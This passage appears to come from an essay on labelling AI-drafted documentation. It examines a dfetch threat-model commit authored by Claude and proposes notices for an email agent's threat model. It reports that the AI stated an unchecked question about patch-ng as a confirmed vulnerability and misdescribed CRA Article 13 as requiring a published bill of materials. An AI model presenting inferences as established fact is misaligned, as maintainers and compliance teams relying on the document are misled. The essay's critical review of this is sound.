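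However, a badly worded notice can do harm. "This document was generated with AI and may contain errors", like "experimental, use at your own risk", warns readers about every line without helping them decide which ones to doubt. Maintainers might also come to treat the warning as a substitute for review. A notice should therefore list what people have checked.

### A threat model with "Claude" as its author

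*Add CRA/EN 18031 threat model* (2026), a commit from 17 April, adds a security page with none of these labels to the documentation of dfetch. The program copies source code from other projects into a developer's own. "CRA" refers to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, under which a manufacturer is responsible for its risk assessment, whoever drafted it.

The commit lists "Claude" as its author. Its message ends with a link to a Claude Code session and has no sign-off or person's name. In one sense this is more open than "Assisted-by: LLM", because anyone who looks up the commit can see that an AI wrote it. But the 537-line page it adds has no notice about AI and no reviewer's name, and neither does the entry in the project's change log. An obvious place for a notice was beside the page's existing note that it covers only the first phase of the work. The commit is the first in a series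 of 28, so a later one may have added a notice or corrected the text.

Much of the page looks useful. It describes six trust boundaries, 23 assets and 15 data flows, and lists eight known gaps, one of which is that the integrity check on a downloaded archive is optional. For many of the existing protections, it names the file that contains the code, and in one case the lines, so a reader can check those claims regardless of who wrote them.

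Other claims are harder to trust without knowing whether a person has read them. Dfetch uses a library called patch-ng to apply patch files, which contain changes to the copied code. In the section on data flows, Claude wrote that the safety of the file paths depends on how patch-ng works internally. But in the list of gaps, it stated as fact that a tampered patch "can write to arbitrary paths". Either Claude had checked patch-ng by then or it had reported an open question as a vulnerability.

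Claude's account of the law has a similar problem. It listed as a gap dfetch's failure to publish a bill of materials, a list of a program's components, with its releases, "as CRA Article 13 requires". The Act requires manufacturers to draw up such a list, but lets them decide whether to share it with users. A company preparing its own compliance documents could easily repeat the mistake, because the sentence names a specific article and sounds like a lawyer's conclusion.

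The page also contains the assumption that developers' workstations are trusted when they run dfetch. This common assumption may well be the maintainers' position, but it is also a decision about scope, because it could lead a triager to close reports of attacks that start on a developer's machine. The page doesn't show whether a maintainer made that decision.

Adding an "Assisted-by" trailer to this commit would give readers no new information. A notice at the top of the document would at least reach people who read the documentation but never open the repository. Tags would help more, because they would require marking both the claim about patch-ng and the assumption about workstations as inferred until somebody confirmed them.

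### A notice for the email agent

The email agent's maintainers could state three facts at the top of their threat model: "Claude Code drafted this document from version 2.1 of the code. The maintainers tested it against eight example reports. Ana Novak approved it on 3 December 2026." They already planned to put a name and date beside each exclusion, so readers can see who is responsible for the most important lines.

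The maintainers could record the exact model in the commit message. Corbet's second reason for naming the model applies better here than in the kernel because the project has one threat model rather than thousands of patches. If researchers later find that a certain model tends to assume that a service sits behind a protected network, as Claude did with Hive, the maintainers will know to recheck their own assumptions. Brauner's complaint about advertising is weaker when the name appears only once or twice a year.

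The notice has to change when the document does. If an assistant revises an exclusion in January and the line about Ana Novak's approval stays at the top, readers will think Novak approved a sentence that Novak has never seen. The maintainers can prevent this by stating in the notice which version of the threat model Novak approved, and by removing the name and date from any changed exclusion until someone approves it again.
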